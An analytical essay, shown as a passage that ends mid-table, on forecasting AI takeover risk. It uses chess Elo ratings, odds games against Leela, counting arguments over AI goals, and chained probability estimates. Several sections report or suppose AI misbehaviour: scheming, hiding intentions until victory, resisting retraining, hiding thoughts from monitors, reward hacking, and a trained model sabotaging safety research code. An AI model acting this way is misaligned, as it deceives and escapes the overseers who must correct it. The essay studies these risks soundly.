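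The thermostat also shows something that is easy to miss in chess, which is that an agent can make every choice perfectly and still fail because it doesn't have enough power. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, and its heater can supply 2,000 watts. The thermostat can keep the room at 20°C until the temperature outside falls below 0°C. At −10°C, the room will cool to 10°C even with the heater on all the time, and a cleverer thermostat wouldn't help.

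### Chess ratings

Chess players can put a number on how confident they should be that the stronger player will win. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed, gives each player a rating based on their results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.909, and a gap of 800 gives 0.990. An expected score of 0.995 requires a gap of about 920 points, roughly the difference between a keen club player and a strong grandmaster.

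The formula works because chess organisations have recorded huge numbers of games under fixed rules, and the next game will be much like those. It also relies on skill being roughly *transitive*: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This isn't true of every game. If three people play rock, paper, scissors, and one always plays rock, another always paper and the third always scissors, they will all end up with the same rating, although the result of every match between them is certain.

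In Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a small-town player called Mr. Humman denies that a number could measure anyone's chess ability. He says players are good at different tactics, so nobody in the "top tier", where he places himself, is really better than anyone else there. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman called Tessa tells him this would require a rating of about 2330, which he doesn't have, and he then loses badly.

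Tessa accepts that chess skill is complicated. She suggests comparing two players' likely moves in every position that might arise and drawing an arrow towards whoever would play better. If 90% of the arrows point to one player, that player will usually win, even though the other would play better in some positions. She adds that transitivity didn't have to hold for chess, but the record of games shows that it does.

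apriiori, in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, replies that a move has no fixed quality for the arrows to measure. Top players study their opponents and sometimes choose a slightly worse opening because a particular opponent won't be ready for it. In principle, someone could memorise a line that beats an engine that always plays the same way, without being good at chess. apriiori grants that Elo mostly works anyway. For large gaps Tessa seems to be right, since preparing for one opponent won't save a beginner from a grandmaster. But the evidence for this comes from the games people have played, so it may not hold if the game changes.

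The formula also can't be checked for very large rating gaps. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts their own rating at about 1100. By the formula, they would beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, once in 24,000 games and the engine Stockfish 14 once in 1.3 million. titotal believes neither figure, and thinks their chance against Carlsen would depend mostly on whether he was drunk, while their chance against Stockfish would be about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

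### Playing with fewer pieces

Strong chess players have long given weaker opponents *odds*, which means starting the game with some of their own pieces missing. titotal used this to find out how much extra material an amateur would need to beat Stockfish at full strength. When the engine started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, the engine won about half the time. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win.

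With an extra queen, titotal avoided complications and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual values, the amateur begins with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides then lose their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook was less useful because it sat in the corner for much of the game, and by the time it came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead.

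titotal concluded that enough material beats any amount of skill. That is true, but Stockfish was a poor engine for finding out how much is enough. Ordinary engines assume that the opponent will reply with the best move. When such an engine is a queen down, every option looks lost, and it has little reason to prefer a trap that most people would fall into.

Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have since built versions for playing at odds, which the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs on his home computers. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025) that the team trained these versions on between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which one side started with missing pieces and the other imitated human play. The engines learned to look for moves that people handle badly.

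For *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen (2025) collected games that people had played online against the version of Leela that starts at least two pieces down, and sorted them by handicap, the human's rating and the time allowed. The 14 handicaps ranged from playing without both knights to playing without the queen and both rooks. Leela always moves quickly, so extra time helps only the human. Leela won more often than Gillen had expected from his own games. He suspects that the sample favours Leela, because people who keep winning get bored or switch to a harder setting, while people who keep losing carry on. Some people may also copy Leela's speed and play worse than usual.

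Matches against strong players avoid some of these problems. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a prize contest held in person at a chess club, partly to rule out cheating. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for beating a version of Leela that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Its report *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) covers a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* covers games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players.

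| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s a move | 83% of 18 games |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 88% of 16 games |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | 68% of 14 games |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3 min + 2 s a move | 75% of 59 games |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s a move | 71% of 31 games |
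| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s a move | 41% of 34 games |

Xiong was the only player to win the $300. Several other grandmasters tried and failed, and Xiong lost more than he won on his first day.

Training an engine for the handicap made a large difference. titotal, rated about 1100, nearly always beat Stockfish when it had no queen. According to Leela Chess Zero, a player needs to be close to International Master level, about 2400, to break even in blitz against the version of Leela trained to play without a queen. Blitz's short time limits account for part of that difference, but an engine's rating at ordinary chess is evidently a poor guide to how large a handicap it can overcome.

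Thinking time also matters a great deal. At rook odds, players rated around 2166 did slightly better in long games than some of the best players in the world did in blitz. Leela Chess Zero estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points. The humans still had to play very accurately. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with accuracies above 90%.

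The value of extra material also depends on the skill of the player who has it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose it. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even when he started without his queen.

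A large enough handicap can still outweigh skill. One of Gillen's commenters, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela within ten attempts when Leela played without bishops or knights. But experts have been bad at guessing how large the handicap must be. For decades they thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would win a long game against any opponent, until actual games showed otherwise.

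### Does "it is intelligent" explain anything?

The word "intelligence" can make a forecast sound better supported than it is. The blogger XiXiDu makes this complaint in *The Futility of Intelligence*, which closely follows Yudkowsky's essay about the word "emergence". XiXiDu takes a prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world, and removes the mention of intelligence. The remaining prediction, that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, is just as informative. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" doesn't seem to lose anything either.

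A commenter answered that "The cheetah will win the race, because it is very fast" is a perfectly good explanation. It rules out a head start or lazy competitors. Similarly, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out superior numbers, better weapons and luck.

Another commenter asked how anyone could tell a brilliant general from a lucky one. Of every 16 ordinary generals who fight four even battles, one on average will win all four by chance. Assume that a brilliant general always wins. If half of all generals are brilliant, one who wins all four battles is about 94% likely to be brilliant. If only one general in a hundred is brilliant, the probability falls to about 14%.

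When we say that Kasparov will win because he is the better player, we are predicting that his record over thousands of games will continue. The claim that an AI will win because it is more intelligent has no such record behind it. It may still be reasonable, but it needs an argument that being better at the tasks people have tested will also decide a conflict that nobody has seen.

### A superintelligence against humanity

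Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can say which weapon or trick it would use. Like the airport prediction, this one depends on what the AI wants, whether it is skilled enough in the setting where it must act, and whether it has the means.

The AI needs a goal that conflicts with human survival, but in the *Tale*, Tessa argues that it would not have to hate anyone. If modern Russia found a portal to another Earth inhabited by hunter-gatherers, she says, it would make more money by taking their land than by trading with them, and only concern for those people would stop it. Mr. Humman appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything. Tessa replies that the gains have to exceed the cost of dealing with the partner. A grandmaster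 gains nothing from a beginner's advice because explaining the question would take longer than answering it.

That is a good answer to Mr. Humman, but it does not establish what an AI would want. An excellent driver will probably reach their destination, but we can't infer from their skill where they are going. But suppose that the AI's goal does conflict with our survival.

Its advantage also has to carry over to the open world. This is partly true by definition, because planning, persuasion and research are all mental tasks. Tessa adds that it could think thousands of times faster than people, run as a thousand copies that share what they learn, and remember the whole scientific literature. When Mr. Humman objects that it would still have to wait for experiments, she points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers once had to work out slowly in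 the laboratory. She also thinks people throughout history have taken years to notice inventions they could already have made.

titotal agrees that the real world offers more ways to outwit an opponent than chess does. It has secrets, new technologies and people who can be persuaded to change sides. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* adds that a losing chess player can only tip over the board, which counts as a forfeit. In a real conflict, there may be no judge to enforce the rules.

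The strongest reply is that the skill in these examples came from practice. Leela learned to play without a rook over hundreds of thousands of games. An AI trying to overthrow humanity couldn't rehearse against the real opponent, and a failed attempt might lead people to shut it down. Gillen quotes a passage by supporters of *AI control*, which aims to get useful work out of AI systems while preventing them from causing harm even if they try to. The passage lists this lack of practice among a scheming AI's disadvantages, along with knowing less about the defences than the people who test those defences.

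Yudkowsky could answer that people would have no practice either. Xiong beat Leela only after a losing first day, and humanity would not get a second chance. This makes it less clear how much the AI's lack of practice would help us, but it also makes the conflict less like the chess games that made the forecast seem safe. An AI far better than us at planning would be the favourite in most contests, but we can't infer from that alone whether its expected score would be 0.9 or 0.999.

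Finally, the prediction assumes that no handicap the AI is likely to face is large enough to stop it. titotal is responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and compares humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles thinks the details of the fight don't matter, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal points out that the same reasoning would have predicted that Stockfish would win without its queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might depend on them for electricity and computers while every army in the world opposed it. People might also have help from less intelligent AIs they could control.

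Leela's results weaken this argument but don't refute it. They show that an agent built to exploit human mistakes can overcome a far larger disadvantage than an ordinary engine can. Nobody has a good way to tell whether humanity would use its resources, such as the world's armies, as well as a master would use an extra knight or only as well as an eight-year-old would.

A better reason to doubt titotal's argument is that chess handicaps are fixed and visible. Both players know the game has started, and the stronger one can't wait until it has its queen back. Commenters replying to titotal argued that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so people would never be in the position titotal describes. The *Tale* ends this way, with Tessa and Mr. Humman still arguing when robots the size of mosquitoes land on their necks and kill them.

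People may also remove the handicap themselves. Gillen largely agrees with supporters of AI control that they could contain systems of roughly human ability. But if such a system fails to solve the problem they gave it, he expects them to keep making it smarter and giving it more tools, even as it looks increasingly able to escape.

Waiting is risky for the AI, however. Its makers might retrain or replace it, or another AI might act first. To stay hidden, it would also have to behave well in every test from the time it first had something to hide, when it might be much less capable than it later became. An AI that is certain to win once it has factories and robots might have had a poor chance a year earlier, when it ran on a few monitored computers.

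How confident we can be that the AI would win therefore depends on when the conflict starts. Near-certainty seems reasonable if the AI already runs much of the economy, people trust it, and its goal conflicts with our survival. But near-certainty doesn't seem reasonable if people catch the AI early, and even a few per cent chance of that could bring the overall forecast below 99%.

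## Which possibilities to count: the step from ice to AI goals

The forecast that humanity would lose also assumes that a superintelligence would want something that conflicts with human survival. Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly would, even though they can't say what it would want. Physicists can justify the way they count the arrangements of a melting ice cube, but it is much harder to justify a way of counting the goals an AI might have.

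In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and compares them to lottery tickets that mostly lose. We can lay out the argument like this:

1. An AI could have any of a great many goals and still do well in training.
2. If a superintelligence pursued one of these goals, people would survive only if it was one of a small number.
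3. Training does not reliably pick one of that small number.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence will almost surely have a goal that leads to everyone's death.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first premise in the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", and in an online supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other…*. They imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks from the owner, or seeing bright colours. Most likely it would have a mixture of these. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn, but a much smarter AI with more options might act very differently depending on which ones it had.

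For the second premise, MIRI points out that people need air, water, food and sunlight to live, and that an AI could use the same matter and energy for almost any goal. People might also build a rival superintelligence, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of them. These reasons apply to so many goals that MIRI thinks we can predict a conflict between the AI and people without knowing the AI's goal.

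Critics usually attack the third premise. To make a modern AI, engineers set up a *neural network*, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training algorithm changes the weights until the network's outputs score well. The engineers don't write the AI's goals into it. MIRI says developers have no method for training a particular goal into a network, or for checking that it is there.

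Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A training method that produced a safe goal half the time would be unreliable, but it would leave us with a 50% chance of survival. To be 99% sure of disaster, we would have to think training succeeds less than 1% of the time. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't step in soon, which requires a success rate below about 10%. So the argument needs a much stronger third premise, and the comparison with lottery tickets is one way to support it.

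### Ice cream and bear fat

Yudkowsky and Soares also support the third premise with their comparison between training and evolution. Aliens who studied our ancestors might have worked out that humans would like fat, sugar and salt, because human bodies need them. They might have predicted that our favourite treat would be bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but we make ice cream. Similarly, we might know a lot about how developers trained an AI and still not know what it would do with its freedom.

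One blogger tested this in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt at a writers' retreat. Six people rated it out of ten and rated ice cream from memory. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one scored them equally. Both averaged 8.5. The tasters were all people willing to try bear fat, so their ratings are weak evidence of what other people would prefer.

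The blogger still thinks Yudkowsky has a point, because the world mass-produces ice cream and not bear fat. But the aliens correctly predicted that we would like something fatty and sweet. They got only the details wrong, and might have come closer if they had considered how hard it is to farm bears. For AI, we need to know whether "leaves people alive" is a broad feature that training can dependably produce, like our taste for sugar, or a detail that could easily turn out differently, like our preference for frozen cream. We don't need to predict every other detail of what the AI wants.

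Our attitude to having children is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares, since it concerns what evolution was selecting for. Few people are eager to donate to sperm and egg banks, although a donor can have hundreds of genetic children. In an online poll, more than 1,500 people said whether they would pay a dollar for a million children to each be born with one of their chromosomes, and about 49% said no. A child gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, so this is equivalent to having about 43,000 children. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, as it went mostly to Yudkowsky's followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

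But evolution is only one case, so we can't infer from it how often a training process fails to produce the intended goal. To get a probability of failure near 1, we need a way to weight the possible goals.

### The cube factory

Under the *principle of indifference*, you should give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to think one is more likely than another. This works for a lottery ticket, but it can give different answers to the same question depending on how you describe the possibilities.

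The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed this with a factory that makes cubes. Suppose all you know is that each cube has a side between 0 and 2 metres. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 metre is 1/2. But the volume of each cube is between 0 and 8 cubic metres, and a side of at most 1 metre means a volume of at most 1 cubic metre. If every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

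| What you treat as equally likely | Full range | Range for sides up to 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of a side | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Areas of a face | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 1/4 |
| Volumes | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 1/8 |

In general, if you spread the probability evenly over the side length raised to the power k, the answer is 1/2^k, which can be any probability between 0 and 1 depending on k. You know equally little about the length, the area and the volume, so the principle gives you no basis for choosing k.

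You could settle the question by finding out how the factory works. If a worker sets the length by spinning a dial, it makes sense to treat lengths as equally likely. If a machine pours a random amount of molten metal into an adjustable mould, it would be better to treat volumes as equally likely. For molecules, the laws of motion help justify the measure physicists use. For an AI's goals, we would need to know in similar detail how training works.

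A blog post, *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), makes the same objection with a puzzle from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Three sensible ways of picking the chord give 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. The post concludes that "random" means nothing until someone specifies how the choice is made. It adds that talking about an AI's "goals" already simplifies a complicated mind, and that this can distort proportions, as a Mercator map does when it makes Greenland look almost as big as Africa.

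One commenter replied that this doesn't help much, because friendly goals would take up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any measure. The cube factory shows why this is a serious reply. The probability that a cube has a side of at most 2 centimetres is one in a hundred if all lengths are equally likely and one in a million if all volumes are. These probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000, but such a small cube is very unlikely under both.

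But if the factory makes dice, nearly every cube will be that small, because somebody has set up the machines to produce a result that would be rare by chance. The post's author gives a similar example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author thinks we don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that just as dependably produces AIs that don't kill us.

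The commenter agreed that the outcome depends mostly on training. He illustrated this with made-up numbers, giving a random superintelligent network about a one in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, a network trained on human writing perhaps 20%, and one with further training maybe 50%. If those numbers were anywhere near right, we could have learned almost nothing about the outcome by counting possibilities.

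### Should neural networks always fail?

The best-known attack on counting arguments is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. It is mainly about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined the case for expecting this in his report *Scheming AIs*. One argument he considered is that an AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, while an honest AI needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one.

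Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning implies neural networks can't learn anything useful. A network *overfits* if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to get the new examples right too, so if we simply counted, we would expect every network to overfit.

Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from only 992 training problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers it could be asked to add and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these assignments get all the training problems right. The network learned to add even though only a tiny share of those assignments also get more than half of the other problems right. They say this share is too small for standard software to compute, but with logarithms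 it comes to roughly one in 10^185,000,000.

Wider networks also usually do better on new examples, even though counting suggests that larger networks should do worse because they can represent more wrong answers.

Networks can represent the bad solutions. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein and his colleagues found them by rewarding networks for doing badly on new examples. In one experiment, these networks got nearly everything right in training but under 53% right on a test where guessing would get 50%. A network trained the ordinary way got 98.5% on the test, although its training passed close to many of the bad solutions.

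This is strong evidence against giving every possible function the same weight. Belrose and Pope go further and conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. That doesn't follow, because if the counting argument is worthless, we have lost one reason to expect scheming but still need positive evidence that training avoids it 999 times out of a thousand. They briefly offer some, arguing for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour suddenly once it can escape. This is reasonable, but it seems too speculative to support 0.1%. An AI could also have a dangerous goal without scheming, so even a probability of zero for scheming wouldn't refute MIRI.

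### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should instead have counted the programs or networks that produce each behaviour, and that some behaviours can be produced by far more of them than others.

Another reader showed how this explains why networks learn rules instead of memorising. A network stored as a one-megabyte computer file has 8 million bits. If it memorises its training examples in a table that fills half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such files. If it uses a simple rule that takes up one kilobyte, 7,992,000 bits are free, so there are 2^7,992,000 such files. Files with the simple rule outnumber the others by a factor of 2^3,992,000, so a count of files correctly predicts that the network will learn the rule.

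Under this measure, each extra bit that a solution needs halves its weight, so counting solutions becomes much the same as preferring simple ones. This avoids the absurd prediction about overfitting, but it leaves open which goals get more weight. Suppose an AI would do equally well in training with one friendly goal or any of a million bad ones. Together, the bad goals have about a thousandth of the friendly goal's weight if each takes 30 more bits to describe, but nearly a thousand times its weight if each takes only 10 more. Nobody knows the right numbers for a real AI.

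Some people think that simplicity favours schemers, because a schemer can have a very simple goal. It will behave well in training whatever it wants, while an honest AI needs a goal that itself produces good behaviour. In his report, Carlsmith complains that people are often vague about what "simple" means here. Hubinger uses it to mean the length of the code for an algorithm. But training a network isn't a search for the shortest code, and Carlsmith thinks that the extra reasoning a schemer must do probably outweighs the simplicity of its goal.

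Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is that an AI may not have a separate goal at all. They expect a network to learn a collection of habits that suit different situations, and they think a "goal" is just our description of how it behaves. They say people instead imagine an AI with a "slot" for its goal and a general-purpose engine for achieving whatever is in the slot, in which case it might make sense to ask what a random slot would contain.

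For example, a hospital could use a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a second program to pick the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. This system has an explicit objective, but Belrose and Pope don't think a longer search would make it scheme to avoid lawsuits. It would find plans that the second program happens to rate too highly, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever without operating on anybody.

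This is a good reason not to assume that every AI has a tidy goal. But MIRI's argument requires only an AI that keeps pushing towards some result when obstacles get in its way, as Stockfish does in chess. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, and such an AI would need some of this persistence. We would still want to know what it is pushing towards, whether its persistence comes from a slot or from many habits.

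Carlsmith's own response to Belrose and Pope relies less on any particular measure. He imagines that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should give a substantial probability to a Chinese restaurant. Carlsmith says we shouldn't change our minds much if we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Similarly, he doesn't think the failure of counting arguments about overfitting is much evidence about scheming.

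That seems right, but it supports only a weak conclusion. Nobody should be 99% sure that Bob had Chinese food, even if 99% of the restaurants were Chinese, because he might love tacos. Carlsmith agrees that evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh the count.

### Developers can steer

AI developers steer training, whereas nobody steers the molecules in a glass of water. Developers choose the examples and rewards, test the result, and train it again if they don't like it. Counting the possible goals an AI could end up with, without accounting for this, is like counting the possible turns on a drive to the airport while ignoring that the driver is trying to get there.

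For this reason, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing AI training to dog breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders decided which dogs would reproduce and what environments they would live in. Many breeds now hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds selected for aggression. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope similarly points out that researchers can penalise an AI for unwanted behaviour. They also adjust the whole network directly, while evolution could shape our brains only through our genes.

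The breeding post mentions another advantage. Our genes contain no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make us care about it directly. A language model learns concepts such as human welfare from the text it reads, so training might be able to connect its motives to them. The post admits that understanding a concept is different from caring about it, and that even superintelligent dogs might be dangerous, since they might replace us with owners who gave them more attention.

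MIRI answers that developers can only select for behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. If you train a tiger not to eat you, MIRI says, you haven't made it care whether you live. It has learned to connect certain actions with the whip, and it might forget this when it gets hungry.

A made-up example shows how this limits testing. Suppose that half of the AIs a company might produce have safe goals, 40% have bad goals that show in their behaviour, and 10% have bad goals that they hide. The company rejects any AI that misbehaves in testing, which catches 99% of those with visible bad goals and none of those with hidden ones. Among the AIs that pass, about 83% are safe, 17% are hiding a bad goal and under 1% are openly bad. Testing has raised the chance of a safe AI from 50% to 83%, but more tests of the same kind could hardly raise it further.

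Developers could do better if they could look inside the network and see what it was trying to do. Researchers are working on this, but MIRI warns that if developers train an AI to avoid suspicious thoughts, it may instead learn to have them in a form nobody recognises.

Correction may also stop working as AI becomes more capable. An AI with almost any goal will achieve less of that goal if somebody replaces it, so MIRI expects a powerful AI to resist being retrained. Developers might not be able to abandon a superintelligence and start again, as a breeder can with a line of aggressive dogs, so they would have to get its goal right before it became too powerful to correct.

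This is the best reply to the steering objection, but it doesn't make success unlikely by itself. Developers get a lot of practice on weaker systems, and an AI can hide a bad goal only after it is clever enough to see why it should. If its goal is already reasonably good by then, it has the same reason to protect that goal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes the worry about strange, inhuman drives seriously, but he is less troubled by it than Yudkowsky and Soares are. He is least worried about systems of middling capability, which he hopes will help make later ones safe.

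### What happens when people train an AI

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute, but experiments can at least show which of several possible goals existing systems tend to acquire in training.

Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and kept going right. Two goals, reaching the coin and going right, had fitted the training equally well, and the AI had learned the wrong one. But the researchers fixed the problem by putting the coin in a random place in only a couple of per cent of the training games. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that countless strange goals would still have fitted those games, and the AI didn't learn any of them.

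Language models can change in more surprising ways. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant gave the user code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

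They then trained another copy on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model didn't become misaligned. Both models had learned to write insecure code, but they behaved very differently on other tasks. This is good evidence for the first premise, and for MIRI's claim that training someone's behaviour doesn't determine their motives.

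It is also evidence against treating all goals as equally likely. If training had fixed what the model did with code and left everything else to chance, there would be no reason for its other answers to turn malicious. Instead, the model seems to have picked up something like the character of a person who would secretly give someone bad code. Such characters are common in human writing, so the model probably didn't have to invent one. The right measure therefore seems to put a lot of weight on a fairly small number of human-like patterns. Some of these are nasty, but they are not the alien goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

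Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, found a similar effect without training a model on deliberately bad answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

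The researchers tried to correct this with ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in chats but was still misaligned when it worked on longer tasks by itself. Someone who tested it only in chats would have thought the correction had worked.

Another method worked much better. During training, the researchers added a line to the model's instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its misalignment in other settings fell by 75% to 90%. The breeding post mentions this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, as an example of what developers can learn by studying how AIs actually behave.

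These results make it hard to defend a success rate below 1% for training, because the outcome depended so heavily on details that developers can change. They don't support Belrose and Pope's 0.1% either, since misaligned behaviour appeared where nobody had trained for it. In both language-model experiments, the researchers knew what had gone wrong because they had arranged it, and neither model was capable enough to stop them from retraining it.

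## Required steps and alternative routes: combining the probabilities

For an AI with bad goals to kill everyone, somebody has to build it, people have to fail to stop it, and it has to be able to defeat humanity. But the AI might have several ways to win, and people might have several ways to survive. A forecaster who has put a probability on each of these still has to combine them, and numbers that look sensible can produce almost any overall probability.

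In a *conjunctive argument*, the conclusion needs every one of several steps to hold. The chain rule gives the probability that they all do:

P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a step if all the earlier steps have happened. If there are five steps and each factor is 80%, the conclusion has a probability of only 33%.

In a *disjunctive argument*, the conclusion follows if any one of several routes succeeds. When the routes are independent, we can multiply their chances of failing and subtract the result from 1:

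P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If ten independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If we don't know whether the routes are independent, that chance could be anywhere from 30%, when they all succeed or fail together, to 100%.

Now suppose that all ten routes require the AI to keep its plans secret, and that it has a 50% chance of doing so. The total chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many routes there are. If each route has an independent 30% chance of working when the plans stay secret, the total is 0.5 × 0.97, or about 49%. Adding a hundred more routes would raise it by about one percentage point.

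This limits what we can infer from the number of ways a superintelligence could win. It might release a virus, take over power stations or persuade an army to fight for it, but all three plans require an AI that wants to defeat us and that nobody catches in time. Plans for extinction may also share a final step, dealing with the survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many different places and conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster need not kill all of them.

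Some routes to disaster skip the early steps. Sienicki and Sienicki mention people using AI to cause harm. The system may then work exactly as its user intends, so making its goals match the user's would not help. They say that each step on a route needs its own evidence, and that we learn little about the overall risk from blocking one route until we have looked at the others and at what they have in common.

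### Three estimates

In August 2015, Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Trump had to stay popular as other candidates got more attention, withstand closer scrutiny, do well in Iowa and New Hampshire, and keep going as his rivals dropped out. Then he had to collect enough delegates and stop the party from denying him the nomination. Silver gave him an even chance of surviving each stage. Since 0.5⁶ is 1.6%, he put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%.

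Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver's later list of his estimates. He had raised the figure to 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December, and 12% or 13% in early January. Trump won the nomination. Silver noted that it is hard to judge the forecast by a single event. But he admitted, as The Advocate reports, that the early figures were "subjective odds", meaning educated guesses, whereas nearly all his site's other forecasts came from statistical models.

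Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the probability that, by 2070, AI would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power nobody meant it to have.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, plans ahead and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
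| It is much harder to build such AI without a tendency to seek power than to build a version that has one but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. An increase that large doesn't require a large change in any one premise. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises would bring the product to 12%.

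In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considered five stages, each of which might save us. An alignment researcher lists them in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, after checking the wording with him.

| What might save us | Chance that it does, if nothing earlier has | Chance that nothing has saved us so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
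| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 27% |
| Developers find better methods that make it safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch it misbehaving and ban it until they can make it safe | 60% | 3.2% |
| It isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

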